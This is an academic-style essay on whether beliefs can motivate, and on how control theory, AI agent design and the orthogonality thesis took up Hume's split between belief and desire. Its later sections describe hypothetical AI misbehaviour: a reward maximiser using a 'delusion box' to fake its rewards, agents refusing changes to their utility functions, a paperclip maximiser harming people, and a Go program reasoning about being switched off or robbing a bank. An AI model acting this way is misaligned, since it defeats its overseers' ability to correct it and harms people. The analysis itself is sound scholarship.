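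Lewis had anticipated this and answered that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory." For almost any desire, we can find a proposition whose credence matches the desire's strength. If you happen to be 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow, your credence in rain matches a desire of strength 0.6. Lewis saw no reason to call a proposition picked in this way the proposition that *A* is objectively good.

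Hájek and Pettit reply that some moral theories give a principled reason to let the content shift. If "this is good" means "I approve of this", what I believe when I call something good depends on my attitudes. A better example is the theory that the right act for a person is the one from which she expects the most good. Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin and then learns that her patient is allergic to it. She now expects much less good from penicillin, so her standard for calling a treatment right has changed with her credences. Yet what counts as good, such as the patient's health, can be as objective as Lewis wanted.

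This answers the charge that the shift is arbitrary, but anyone who accepts it concedes a good deal to Hume, because the doctor's belief that a treatment is right is then partly a belief about what she expects. Hájek and Pettit admit that Hume surely meant to separate desires from beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on them, and that Lewis's result supports him on that point.

Piller argues that everyone needs a reply of this kind. If no belief could rationally require a desire, an egoist could not be required to want what he believes is best for himself, and even a Humean who worked out which option had the highest expected utility could not be required to want it. Piller concludes that Lewis's argument proves too much. He proposes that degrees of goodness are themselves expectations, so evidence changes the content of a belief about them. In the same way, if new evidence raises your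 credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.6, you go from being certain that your credence is 0.3 to being certain that it is 0.6, without misusing the evidence.

### Campbell's objection

Campbell accepts Invariance and still thinks that the proof fails. Let *H* be the proposition that something good happens. It is trivially true that *H* would be good, so by Lewis's equation V(*H*) = 1, and similarly V(not-*H*) = 0. Since 1 and 0 are the ends of the scale, every possibility in which *H* is true must have a value of 1 and every other possibility a value of 0. Averaging over the ways *A* could be true then gives V(*A*) = C(*H* | *A*), and therefore

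C(*A*°) = C(*H* | *A*)

Campbell concludes that Lewis was wrong to divide an agent's credence between *A* and *A*° as though they were separate propositions. If credence in *A*° is always a conditional credence, learning *A* can't change it, and learning anything else can't destroy this independence.

But the table assumes only that *A*° is a proposition, true in some possibilities and false in others. Campbell has shown that the thesis needs a proposition whose credence always equals a conditional credence, and Lewis argued in 1976 that no such proposition exists. Campbell considers this reply and answers that it would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave. He also says he believes the 1976 result is mistaken, but leaves his reasons for another occasion. Without those reasons, he seems to have given another argument for Lewis's conclusion.

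### What a rational agent has to want

Campbell lists Ruth Weintraub and Steven Daskal among the critics who say that Lewis attacked a view no sensible opponent of Hume would hold. One reason to agree is that Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome news would be, and good news is less welcome if you already expected it. Surviving the day is just as good whether or not you expected to, so someone who thinks goodness is objective has no reason to equate her credence that survival is good with how welcome the news of it would be.

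Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that the thesis is anti-Humean. It concerns what rational people want, and even Smith allows that rationality might require certain beliefs and desires to go together. A Humean could therefore accept the thesis, as long as irrational people can still have the belief without the desire. They also point out that if the thesis were about everyone, we could refute it without mathematics, since people often fail to want what they think is good.

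Lewis's proof refutes his own equation if "*A* is good" is an ordinary proposition with a fixed content and agents can learn propositions that mix fact and value. It does not refute the claim that a rational agent's desires must follow the goodness she expects. Bradley and Stefánsson's draft, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), argues that decision theory is general enough to accommodate many theories of value and motivation. An agent can be unsure what is good, try to find out, and come to want different things as a result, as some later machine designs are meant to do.

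But decision theory doesn't require anyone to be like this. The agent who takes a neighbour's umbrella, knowing that it is wrong, has consistent credences and utilities and obeys Jeffrey's formula. Broome's equation holds for him if the goodness of a world is just how much he likes it, but not if goodness also depends on what happens to the neighbour. To show that he is irrational, an opponent of Hume would have to show that a rational agent must value worlds by how good they really are. Neither Lewis's proof nor the replies to it settle whether this is true.

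## How control theory and AI adopted the two-part agent (1960s–2012)

While philosophers argued about whether beliefs can motivate, engineers were designing machines that kept estimates and aims apart. An autopilot must hold an aircraft on course despite gusts and slightly inaccurate instruments, and it is very hard to work out directly the best response to every sequence of readings. In the 1960s control theorists proved that, under certain conditions, they could divide this job in two without making the autopilot any worse. One part estimates where the aircraft is, and the other decides how to steer as if that estimate were exact. The proof of this result, called the separation principle, requires only a quantity to minimise and some assumptions about noise. It uses no theory of human motivation, so control theorists reached the two-part agent independently of Hume.

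### Estimating first, steering second

In the standard version, as *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) explains, a Kalman filter estimates hidden quantities from noisy readings and a regulator acts on the estimates. The system has to obey two linear equations:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ + *w*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *Cx*ₜ + *v*ₜ

Here *x* is the state of the system, *u* is the controller's action and *y* is the reading, while *w* and *v* are random disturbances with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. *A* describes how the system moves by itself, *B* how actions change it, and *C* what the instruments measure. The controller should minimize the sum of the squared errors and the squared effort used to correct them. If it could measure the state exactly, its best action would be −*Kx*, where the gain *K* determines how strongly it reacts to an error. When it can't,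 its best action is −*Kx̂*, with the same gain applied to the filter's estimate *x̂*.

Suppose a boat has one course correction left to make. Its computer predicts that the boat is 10 metres to the right of its course, with a variance of 4. A satellite reading, whose error has a variance of 1, puts the boat 15 metres to the right. The Kalman filter moves the estimate 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of the way from the prediction to the reading, which gives 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 metres.

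The controller now chooses a correction *u*. Suppose the cost is the square of the boat's final distance from its course, plus *r* × *u*² for fuel. The expected cost is

(*x̂* + *u*)² + *V* + *ru*²

where *V* is the variance of the boat's true position around the estimate. The correction has no effect on *V*, so the controller can ignore it, and the cost is lowest when *u* = −*x̂*/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 1, the controller should correct half the estimated error and move the boat 7 metres to the left. The argument also works when there are many corrections to come. The filter knows about each correction and allows for it, so no way of steering makes the boat's future position easier or harder to estimate.

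| | Weight on the reading | Estimated error | Gain *K* | Size of *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original boat | 0.8 | 14 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Noisier receiver (variance 4) | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 6.25 |
| Dearer fuel (*r* = 3) | 0.8 | 14 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Rudder twice as powerful | 0.8 | 14 | 0.4 | 5.6 |

A noisier receiver changes only the filter, and more expensive fuel changes only the controller. The last row shows that the controller depends on facts about what its actions do as well as on the costs. With the new rudder the boat moves by 2*u*. The best gain falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the boat moves 11.2 metres instead of 7, although the estimate and the aims are the same. Belief and desire are therefore not cleanly divided between the two parts, since the controller contains beliefs even though the filter contains no desires. These are means-end beliefs, so this fits the Humean theory rather well.

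The separation principle can fail when actions affect what the instruments reveal. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed that it does not hold for systems in which the reading depends on the product of the state and the action. In the simplest case the reading is *ux* plus noise, so when a boat isn't steering, the reading gives no information about where it is. Steering now also provides information, so the controller can no longer ignore *V*. They also showed that in some settings the standard controller is at a local maximum of the cost function it is supposed to minimise.

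### Newell's principle and the return of utility

AI researchers began with puzzles, games and theorems, where a program either reaches its goal or does not. In *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell (1980) proposed that we can describe a computer by what it knows and what it is trying to achieve, without mentioning its program or circuits. We often describe people this way. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and said she would meet us there, we expect her to come.

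Newell's law for predicting such systems is the principle of rationality, under which an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Later authors usually cite the 1982 journal version. For Newell, a goal is knowledge of a state of affairs, and it differs from the agent's other knowledge only because the agent keeps it separately and strives to bring that state about. This is very close to Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective, whose lists can contain the same words but serve different purposes. But Newell said he had drawn the idea from AI practice, where researchers had long treated their programs this way.

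The principle often does not determine what an agent will do. Newell added that if two actions both lead to a goal, the agent selects both as candidates, and that it prefers an action that achieves two goals to one that achieves only one of them. He thought that dealing with conflicting goals and uncertain results would require adding preferences and expected values, an approach he credited to game theory and decision theory, citing von Neumann and Morgenstern. But he rejected going as far as a complete utility function. He wrote that this "actually abandons the enterprise", because such a function specifies every choice directly, without using knowledge of the task to connect actions with goals.

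Newell's complaint is fair if an economist infers the utility function from a complete set of choices, because the function then already contains the choices it is supposed to explain. It is less fair to an agent that has utilities for outcomes and uses a world model to find out which actions lead to them, since that agent does use its knowledge to connect actions with goals. Such an agent can also choose between a likely small success and an unlikely large one, whereas Newell's basic principle gives no way to make that choice.

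AI researchers soon turned to agents of this kind. In *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), Eric Horvitz, John Breese and Max Henrion argued that AI and decision science had common roots and similar goals. They described new tools that made it practical for computers to reason with probabilities and utilities. One was the influence diagram, which has separate nodes for what an agent is uncertain about, what it can choose and what it values.

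Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made the design standard in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). They pointed out that many routes will get a taxi to its destination, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper, and a goal that is either met or missed cannot distinguish between them. Their utility-based agent therefore predicts the state that each action will lead to and calculates that state's utility. The textbook credits Ramsey with first deriving utilities from preferences. It mentions Hume for his views on induction, but credits Aristotle with the idea that we deliberate about means and not ends.

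### The tiger behind the door

A taxi rarely knows the full state of the roads. AI researchers took the general method for acting on such incomplete information from operations research, as Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman acknowledge in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* traces the method to Karl Åström's work in 1965.

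The method has to do more than a Kalman filter. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Averaging the two would put it between the fifth and sixth floors, where it almost certainly isn't. The robot needs a credence for every place it might be, and the paper calls this set of credences its belief state.

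Suppose the agent does action *a* and then observes *o*. Its new credence that the world is in state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) = O(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σ T(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *b*(*s*) / P(*o* | *a*, *b*)

T(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that the action takes the world from state *s* to state *s*′, and the sum runs over every state the world might have been in. O(*s*′, *a*, *o*) is the probability of observing *o* in the new state. The division makes the credences add up to 1, and the formula does not include rewards.

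The belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the rest of the agent's history adds no information about the present state of the world. The agent can discard that history, because its next belief state depends only on its present one, its action and its next observation. We can therefore treat belief states as the states of a new decision problem in which the agent always knows its current state. In this problem, the reward for an action is the average of its rewards in the possible states of the world, weighted by the agent's credences. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly and follows the best policy for the new problem will also behave optimally in the original one.

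In their best-known example, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door is worth 10, and opening the tiger's door is worth −100. The agent can also listen, which is worth −1, and the growl will seem to come from the tiger's door 85% of the time.

At first the agent's credence that the tiger is on the left is 0.5, so opening either door has an expected value of −45. After one growl from the left, its credence is 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than paying 1 to listen again. If the second growl also comes from the left, the agent's credence rises to

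0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the credence returns to 0.5. An agent that has heard left, right and left has the same credence as one that has heard a single growl from the left, and has no reason to act differently.

If the agent instead wanted to find the tiger, as a photographer might, opening the tiger's door would be worth 10 and opening the other would be worth −100, perhaps because the noise would scare the tiger off for good.

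| Growls heard, all from the left | Credence that the tiger is on the left | Right-hand door, for escaping | Right-hand door, for the photograph | Left-hand door, for the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 | −45 | −45 |
| One | 0.85 | −6.5 | −83.5 | −6.5 |
| Two | 0.97 | 6.7 | −96.7 | 6.7 |

Both agents have the same credences, but after two growls they open opposite doors. A programmer could turn one into the other by changing only the rewards and recomputing the best policy.

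Desires can still affect what an agent ends up believing, because they affect how much evidence it gathers. A photographer who has one try and loses only 1 by opening the wrong door does best to open a door after a single growl, with a credence of 0.85. The agent that fears the tiger responds to each growl in the same way, but it has more to lose, so it keeps listening and becomes more certain.

An agent can also behave optimally here without calculating any credences. In one version of the problem, the tiger moves to a random door each time the agent opens one, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The best policy is to listen until one side is two growls ahead and then open the other door. A machine can follow this policy by tracking the difference between the two counts. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a machine a plan graph. How much it must remember depends on the accuracy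 of the growls and on the rewards. If growls were right only 65% of the time, it would have to wait until one side was five ahead. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were only 10, and later rewards counted for only slightly less than earlier ones, one growl would be enough and the machine would have less to track.

### Are beliefs and desires features of optimal behaviour?

Fernando Rosas argued in a 2026 post that separation results let us derive beliefs and desires instead of assuming them. (LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page dates the post to 31 August.) He began with the problem of finding, for every history of actions and observations, the next action that earns the most reward in the long run. The problem doesn't mention beliefs, but we can always solve it in two stages, by first turning the history into a belief state and then choosing an action based on that state. Rosas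 identifies the first stage with belief and the second with desire, because only the second uses the reward.

The separation principle improves on the representation theorems, which only describe an agent's choices, because engineers can use it to build an agent from two working parts. Desires enter only in the second part, but that part also contains beliefs about what actions do, as in the example of the boat's rudder.

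Rosas acknowledged that the argument takes the reward as given, so it explains why desires can be separate from beliefs but not why an agent has any desires. In *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, published eight days earlier, he had tried to avoid this assumption by describing an agent by the range of results it could bring about and deriving utilities from that range. This may show which utilities could describe an agent, but it doesn't determine what the agent wants, because two people with the same abilities can want very different things.

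Starting from a reward also hides the problem of Ann and Bob, who made the same choices with different credences and utilities. A second agent could start out thinking the tiger is twice as likely to be on the left as on the right, but have gains and losses, including the penalty for listening, that are all half as large when the tiger is on the left. As long as the tiger stays where it is, the differences cancel and this agent makes the same choices as the original one, so only someone who looks at the program can tell them apart.

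The separation principle also describes how we could build an optimal agent, not how any particular agent works. A table listing the best action for every possible history would do equally well, and so would the machine that tracks growls. Rosas accepted this, but suggested that any agent close to optimal must compute something as informative as the belief state. Some of his colleagues had already looked for belief states inside trained networks. A reader objected that beliefs about things that will never matter to us are wasteful, and Rosas agreed that an efficient agent would estimate only what is relevant to its task. An agent choosing between the doors, for example, could ignore their colour.

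The objection is more serious for agents with limited time and memory, which includes every real agent. Planning with belief states takes so much computation that even many problems with only a few states and actions can't be solved exactly in practice. A real agent must therefore choose what to keep track of, and that choice depends on what it wants. Rosas concluded that the split between world model and utility function can fail in such agents, and that goals come to drive inference.

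A Humean can accept much of this. Sinhababu already thought that desires direct attention, and wanting a pie can make you think about pies without making you believe that there is one. But engineers then have less reason to build the two parts separately. If an engineer gives a small robot a new goal, she may also have to change what it remembers, because its old estimates might leave out what it now needs to know.

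### Rewards and the things behind them

The agent with the tiger knows from the start how growls and doors work. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter dropped this assumption in the early 2000s. He combined decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, in which simpler hypotheses receive more weight, to define an ideal agent called AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its formula, which in outline is

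*a*ₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The last sum is AIXI's world model. It runs over every computer program *q* that would produce a given series of observations and rewards in response to a given series of actions. Each extra bit in a program's length, ℓ(*q*), halves its weight. The bracketed expression adds up the rewards from now until a final time *m*. The remaining sums average over what AIXI might observe, and at each step AIXI takes the action with the highest average.

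Suppose that only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a credence of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. If the shorter program predicts that only the left lever will give a reward of 1 and the longer one that only the right lever will, pulling the left lever has an expected reward of 0.8. If AIXI pulls it and gets no reward, it rules out the shorter program. Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal in a certain sense but that no computer could run it.

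AIXI has a sophisticated world model but a crude objective. Its reward is a number that arrives with its observations, so it would value a lit room or a safe child only as a means of getting that number. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving such an agent a delusion box, a device that lets the agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the box to show itself the highest reward forever.

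Hibbard (2012) sets out the reasoning in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Suppose the highest reward is 1 and honest work earns an average of 0.9 if the box exists. If *p* is the agent's credence that the box exists, using it is worth at least *p*, and not using it is worth at most 0.9*p* + (1 − *p*). Using the box is therefore worth more once *p* is above about 0.91. An agent that explores its surroundings can become that confident, and then it will choose the box.

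Bill Hibbard's solution came from thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he wanted them to be happy. He judged how they were doing by his mental model of the world, not by what he could see. If he watched a film that evening, he would see things that weren't happening, but they wouldn't change his opinion of how the dogs were doing.

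He therefore proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. Given its history, the agent looks for the program that best explains what it has observed. It then averages the utility of the program's possible internal states, weighted by how likely each is:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

where *h* is the history of actions and observations, *q* is the program, and *z* is a history of its internal states. If such an agent wants the dogs to be happy, a delusion box that shows it happy dogs is of no use. Its model includes the box, and predicts that the dogs themselves will be no happier. By blocking the agent's view of them, the box may also stop it from noticing when they need something.

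This brings machine objectives much closer to ordinary desires. Nora wants to drink tea, not merely to have the experience of drinking it. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* makes the same distinction by removing the reward from a decision problem, which leaves a world model, and then adding different utility functions. Agents with the same world model could value states of the environment, their own internal states, their observations or their actions. For example, a bot might value only an observation, such as seeing a perfect virtual world, or only an action, such as twitching.

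The drawback is that the utility function must refer to things in a model the agent has not yet learned. Hibbard suggested giving the agent specifications to match against the model once it has learned it. To identify a particular person, for example, a designer could supply a name and address, a description and some photographs. If nothing in the model fits, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard admitted that this would not work in every environment, and he supported it with two simple examples rather than a general proof.

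An agent may also discover that its goal uses concepts that do not fit the real world, which Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis. For example, a machine whose task is to protect a river might come to model the landscape as nothing but moving molecules. It would then have to decide which molecules count as the river, and its old utility function may not specify this. In the simple two-part agent, learning revises P and leaves U alone, but here a change in the agent's beliefs requires it to reinterpret what it wants.

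Hibbard also considered agents that can rewrite themselves, and proved that under some common assumptions they will not choose to change their utility functions. For example, the agent that wants to escape will refuse a pill that would turn it into the photographer, because after two growls from the left, the photographer would open the left-hand door. Opening that door is worth about −96.7 by the agent's present rewards.

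### The agent inside its world

In the models described so far, the agent and its environment are separate and exchange actions and observations. Hibbard acknowledged in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that one could call this a Cartesian dualist view, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. Real agents are part of their environments, which can damage them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original AIXI in the same terms. AIXI is defined as if nothing in its environment could overwrite its policy.

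Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on a screen and affects only with a controller. His mind can hold every game he might be playing. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it. She is made of the same kind of stuff as everything else, and there may be other agents very like her. It is unclear where she ends and her environment begins, so it is also unclear which events count as her actions.

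This causes a problem for expected utility, which depends on P(*o* | *a*), the probability of an outcome given an action. Suppose Emmy can take either five dollars or ten, and knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the ten. Her probability of taking the five is then 0, so calculating the probability of any outcome given that she takes it means dividing 0 by 0, which is undefined.

An agent that reasons by proof can do even worse. Suppose it looks for a proof of what it would get by taking each bill, takes the five if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Consider the statement "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent could prove this, it would take the five, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent does not take the ten, and in standard logic an "if" statement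 is true whenever its first part is false. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this implication, and by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, it can then prove the statement. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes five dollars when it could have had ten.

Other agents cause a different problem because AIXI considers only environments that a computer could generate or approximate in a certain way, and AIXI itself cannot be generated or approximated that way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an AIXI agent therefore does not consider a world containing another AIXI agent, so guarantees that assume the true environment is among those considered do not apply. The most direct repair is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail, but *Formalizing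 Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that nobody had proved it and reports results both for and against the approach.

This doesn't refute Hume, whose theory was about people, who live inside the world they act on. Emmy could still believe that there are ten dollars on the table and separately want them. But the mathematical case for dividing her into an estimator and a chooser depends on a boundary between agent and world, which Alexei has and she lacks. Her estimator would have to predict what her chooser will do, and her actions might change both, since both are parts of the world.

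## Whether the orthogonality thesis depends on Hume (2010 to the present)

The agent that wants to escape the tiger and the agent that wants to photograph it can share a world model. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a much more general claim, the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human being, it might turn everything within reach, including us, into paperclips.

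Many people feel that a machine this clever would see that paperclips aren't worth it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that more intelligent machines will also be more moral. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, sets out an argument for this, which he calls the motivating belief objection. In its moral form it has three steps:

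1. A sufficiently intelligent machine would have true moral beliefs.
2. Such beliefs motivate whoever has them.
3. This motivation prevails over the machine's other motives.

It follows that a superintelligence would act well. Step 1 assumes that there are objective moral facts (moral realism) and that a clever enough mind could discover them. Step 2 assumes motivational internalism, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines as a necessary link between sincerely judging an act right or wrong and having at least some motivation to act accordingly.

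A Humean rejects step 2. Like the agent that took its neighbour's umbrella, the machine could know that its plan is wrong and carry on because it has no desire to avoid doing wrong. Bostrom therefore wrote that his thesis "can draw support from" the Humean theory of motivation. But he added that the thesis does not presuppose the theory, and gave three ways it could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have other desires that override its moral motives, contrary to step 3. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate, contrary to step 1. Or it might have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires, in which case the objection would not apply to it.

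The philosopher David Chalmers had discussed the same dispute in 2010, but in terms of rationality. On Hume's view, a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If intelligence brings this kind of rationality, machines that keep making themselves more intelligent should also become more moral. Chalmers leaned towards Hume without being certain, and noted that even a Kantian might think a system can be intelligent without being rational in this sense.

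To predict what a machine will do, we need to know what motivates it. Even if Kant was right about which values are rational, a machine might keep acting on a desire it knew to be irrational, as Pigden's mantis does.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between 7% and 41% of them hold both views. The figure would be 27% if the two views were independent, but Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so it is probably lower.

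### Desires that override moral motives

Suppose a machine wants paperclips and can build its factory in one of two places. A factory by the river would poison a village's water. One on the hill would harm nobody but make 1% fewer paperclips. The machine believes that poisoning the village is wrong, and this belief motivates it as much as a loss of 60 units of utility would.

| Utility of the paperclips made by the river | River, less 60 for the wrong | Hill | What the machine does |
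|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 99 | Builds on the hill |
| 10,000 | 9,940 | 9,900 | Builds by the river |

If the hill were not available, both machines would poison the village, because even 40 is better than nothing. But the machine in the top row acts well when doing so requires little sacrifice. Bostrom's reply therefore requires a desire that outweighs the moral motive even when the machine could avoid the harm with very little sacrifice, not just one that usually outweighs it. In this example, the machine would have to value the paperclips at more than 6,000.

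Such a strong desire seems possible, because internalism guarantees some moral motivation but sets no limit on the strength of other motives. Danaher expects a staunch realist to answer that moral beliefs also produce overwhelming motivation. That claim goes well beyond internalism, and it is hard to reconcile with how often people do what they believe is wrong. The realist could blame human irrationality, but would then have to explain why a superintelligence could not be irrational in the same way.

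The reply does limit Bostrom's thesis. If every highly intelligent agent has moral motives, then none has making paperclips as its only final goal, though some would still behave as if they did.

### Skill without moral belief

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers think that certain goals are irrational in themselves. He borrowed an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on future Tuesdays. On a Monday, the man would rather face agony the next day than the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, but the man might still be excellent at planning for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

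Critics have complained that this definition begs the question, because if intelligence is only the ability to get what you want, an intelligent agent could by definition want anything. The definition does make the thesis easier to defend, since nobody can refute the thesis by pointing out that making paperclips is a stupid goal. But the thesis could still be false, because planning well might require moral understanding, and moral understanding might change what an agent wants. Bostrom's reason for choosing the definition was also partly practical, since a machine that plans brilliantly can do enormous harm whether or not we would call it rational.

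*The Domain of Orthogonality*, a forum post, makes a better objection while accepting his definition. It argues that a machine turning the world into paperclips would have to predict the people trying to stop it. Their behaviour depends partly on moral truths, so the machine would have to learn these truths. If knowing them is enough to motivate the machine, it would then change its plans. Self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of the space of possible agents, including most superintelligences whose goals harm people. The post allows for exceptions, such as a machine so powerful that it doesn't matter what people do.

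The weak point is the assumption that predicting people requires sharing their moral beliefs. An anthropologist with no religion can predict when the villagers she studies will fast, because she knows what they think God requires. Similarly, a machine could predict protests against a dam from people's belief that the dam is unjust, without having its own view of justice. Even if people protest because the dam really is unjust, as a realist might reply, the machine could predict the protests just as well from the flooded farms and broken promises that make it unjust. *The Domain of Orthogonality* itself concedes that merely implicit knowledge of moral truths might not motivate.

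Danaher thinks Bostrom's reply resembles an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Evolution favours whatever helps genes survive, and Plantinga thinks this could include false beliefs. A machine might likewise achieve its goals without having true beliefs about everything. One difference is that people will guide the development of AI and will presumably want its beliefs to be true. Danaher still finds Bostrom's claim hard to refute, because Bostrom only has to say that intelligence does not guarantee true beliefs about morality in particular.

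*Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral facts with mathematical ones, and points out that it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI proves a theorem. This gives a realist a fair reason to expect a superintelligence to reach true moral conclusions, but no reason to expect those conclusions to motivate it, since theorems don't normally motivate anyone to act.

Dung grants step 2 in its strongest form, on which nobody can sincerely judge that an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Internalists have to explain amoralists, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but has no wish to follow it. They usually say that she is only using moral words as other people do, without making genuine moral judgements. Dung says the same of a machine that tells us killing is wrong and then turns us all into paperclips. Internalism allows such a machine to exist but implies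 that it has not really judged killing to be wrong. The machine lacks a motive to avoid killing, and becoming more intelligent would not provide one.

McDowell would say that the machine does not see the situation as a kind person would. For this to count against the orthogonality thesis, he would also have to show that it makes the machine worse at predicting or planning. Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only people who are practically rational or psychologically normal, and a superintelligence might be neither.

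### Minds without beliefs or desires

Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might have nothing like beliefs or desires is the hardest to assess. Danaher struggles to imagine such a machine, partly because it is unclear what would count as the equivalent of a belief or desire. The machine that deals with the tiger by counting growls has no credences, but it can do only one simple task. Bostrom also requires that someone could build the machine he describes to pursue any given goal, so some part of it would do much of what a desire does.

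A machine that merely lacked *separate* beliefs and desires would not support his argument, because all its states might be besires, which are beliefs and desires at once. Its view of what is good would then also move it to act, as the objection describes.

*Meta-ethics and AI* suggests another unfamiliar kind of mind, an AI that could commit itself to a course of action because of its moral judgements, even though those judgements do not motivate it and it has no relevant desires. But if the commitment disposes the AI to carry out the action, the commitment is a desire by Smith's definition.

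The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* goes further and denies that rational people have final goals. It argues that they fit their actions to practices, which have their own standards for doing well, and that AIs should do the same. Even if this is the right way to build an AI, it may still be possible to build one that maximises paperclips.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that any goal can go with any amount of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. But they think people who fear losing control of a superintelligence are imagining a machine with general intelligence, like ours but greater. Such a machine, they argue, should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as humans can. They conclude that the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two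 senses and is therefore invalid.

They also ask whether a machine with only instrumental intelligence could be dangerous enough. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It threatens nobody as long as it thinks only about moves on the board. To be dangerous, it has to think about the wider world and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can realise all that couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to assume that it can have only the thoughts that make it dangerous.

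Their list of thoughts that the machine supposedly can't have includes some that Bostrom could easily allow. One is that dominating the world might involve suffering. A good planner will know that, just as it knows that its opponent wants money. The thought that some goals are better than others is harder to allow. Dung replies that a superintelligence could have this thought too, and might write excellent papers about it. But if it wants only paperclips, it has no motive to adopt a better goal, because it expects that it would then make fewer paperclips.

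Dung's reply relies on the idea that something can motivate the machine only by serving goals it already has. This is very close to Sinhababu's principle that reasoning changes a desire only if it starts from another one, so the argument again relies on a Humean claim. But Sinhababu had to defend the principle as a truth about human beings, whereas a paperclip maximiser is possible if somebody could build just one machine that works this way. Dung allows that people may work differently.

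Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a paperclip maximiser that lets its goal change is not making a mistake. This weakens the case for expecting such machines to preserve their goals, but gives no reason to expect that a changed goal would be more benign.

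Müller and Cannon also consider the Humean possibility that a machine knows its goals are wrong but isn't motivated to act differently. They then ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. These questions don't address the case that worries people, because a machine can lack moral motivation and still be strongly motivated to make paperclips. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) likewise concludes that their criticism doesn't defeat the standard argument for existential risk.

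### Arguing from possible designs

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, leaves moral realism aside because philosophers disagree about it and no experiment can settle it. He asks instead which machines could exist. When he posted the paper on a forum, he wrote that it would succeed if it meant that people who expect clever machines to be good had to argue for this instead of assuming it.

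Armstrong starts with AIXI, whose formula works with any reward signal and has no place for a belief that the reward is not worth having. He then imagines a similar agent with unlimited resources and some goal *G*. This agent tries to design a machine that can exist in our world and will pursue *G* efficiently. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must say that for some *G* the agent is bound to fail, and that a human society would fail too, even with a million years and huge resources.

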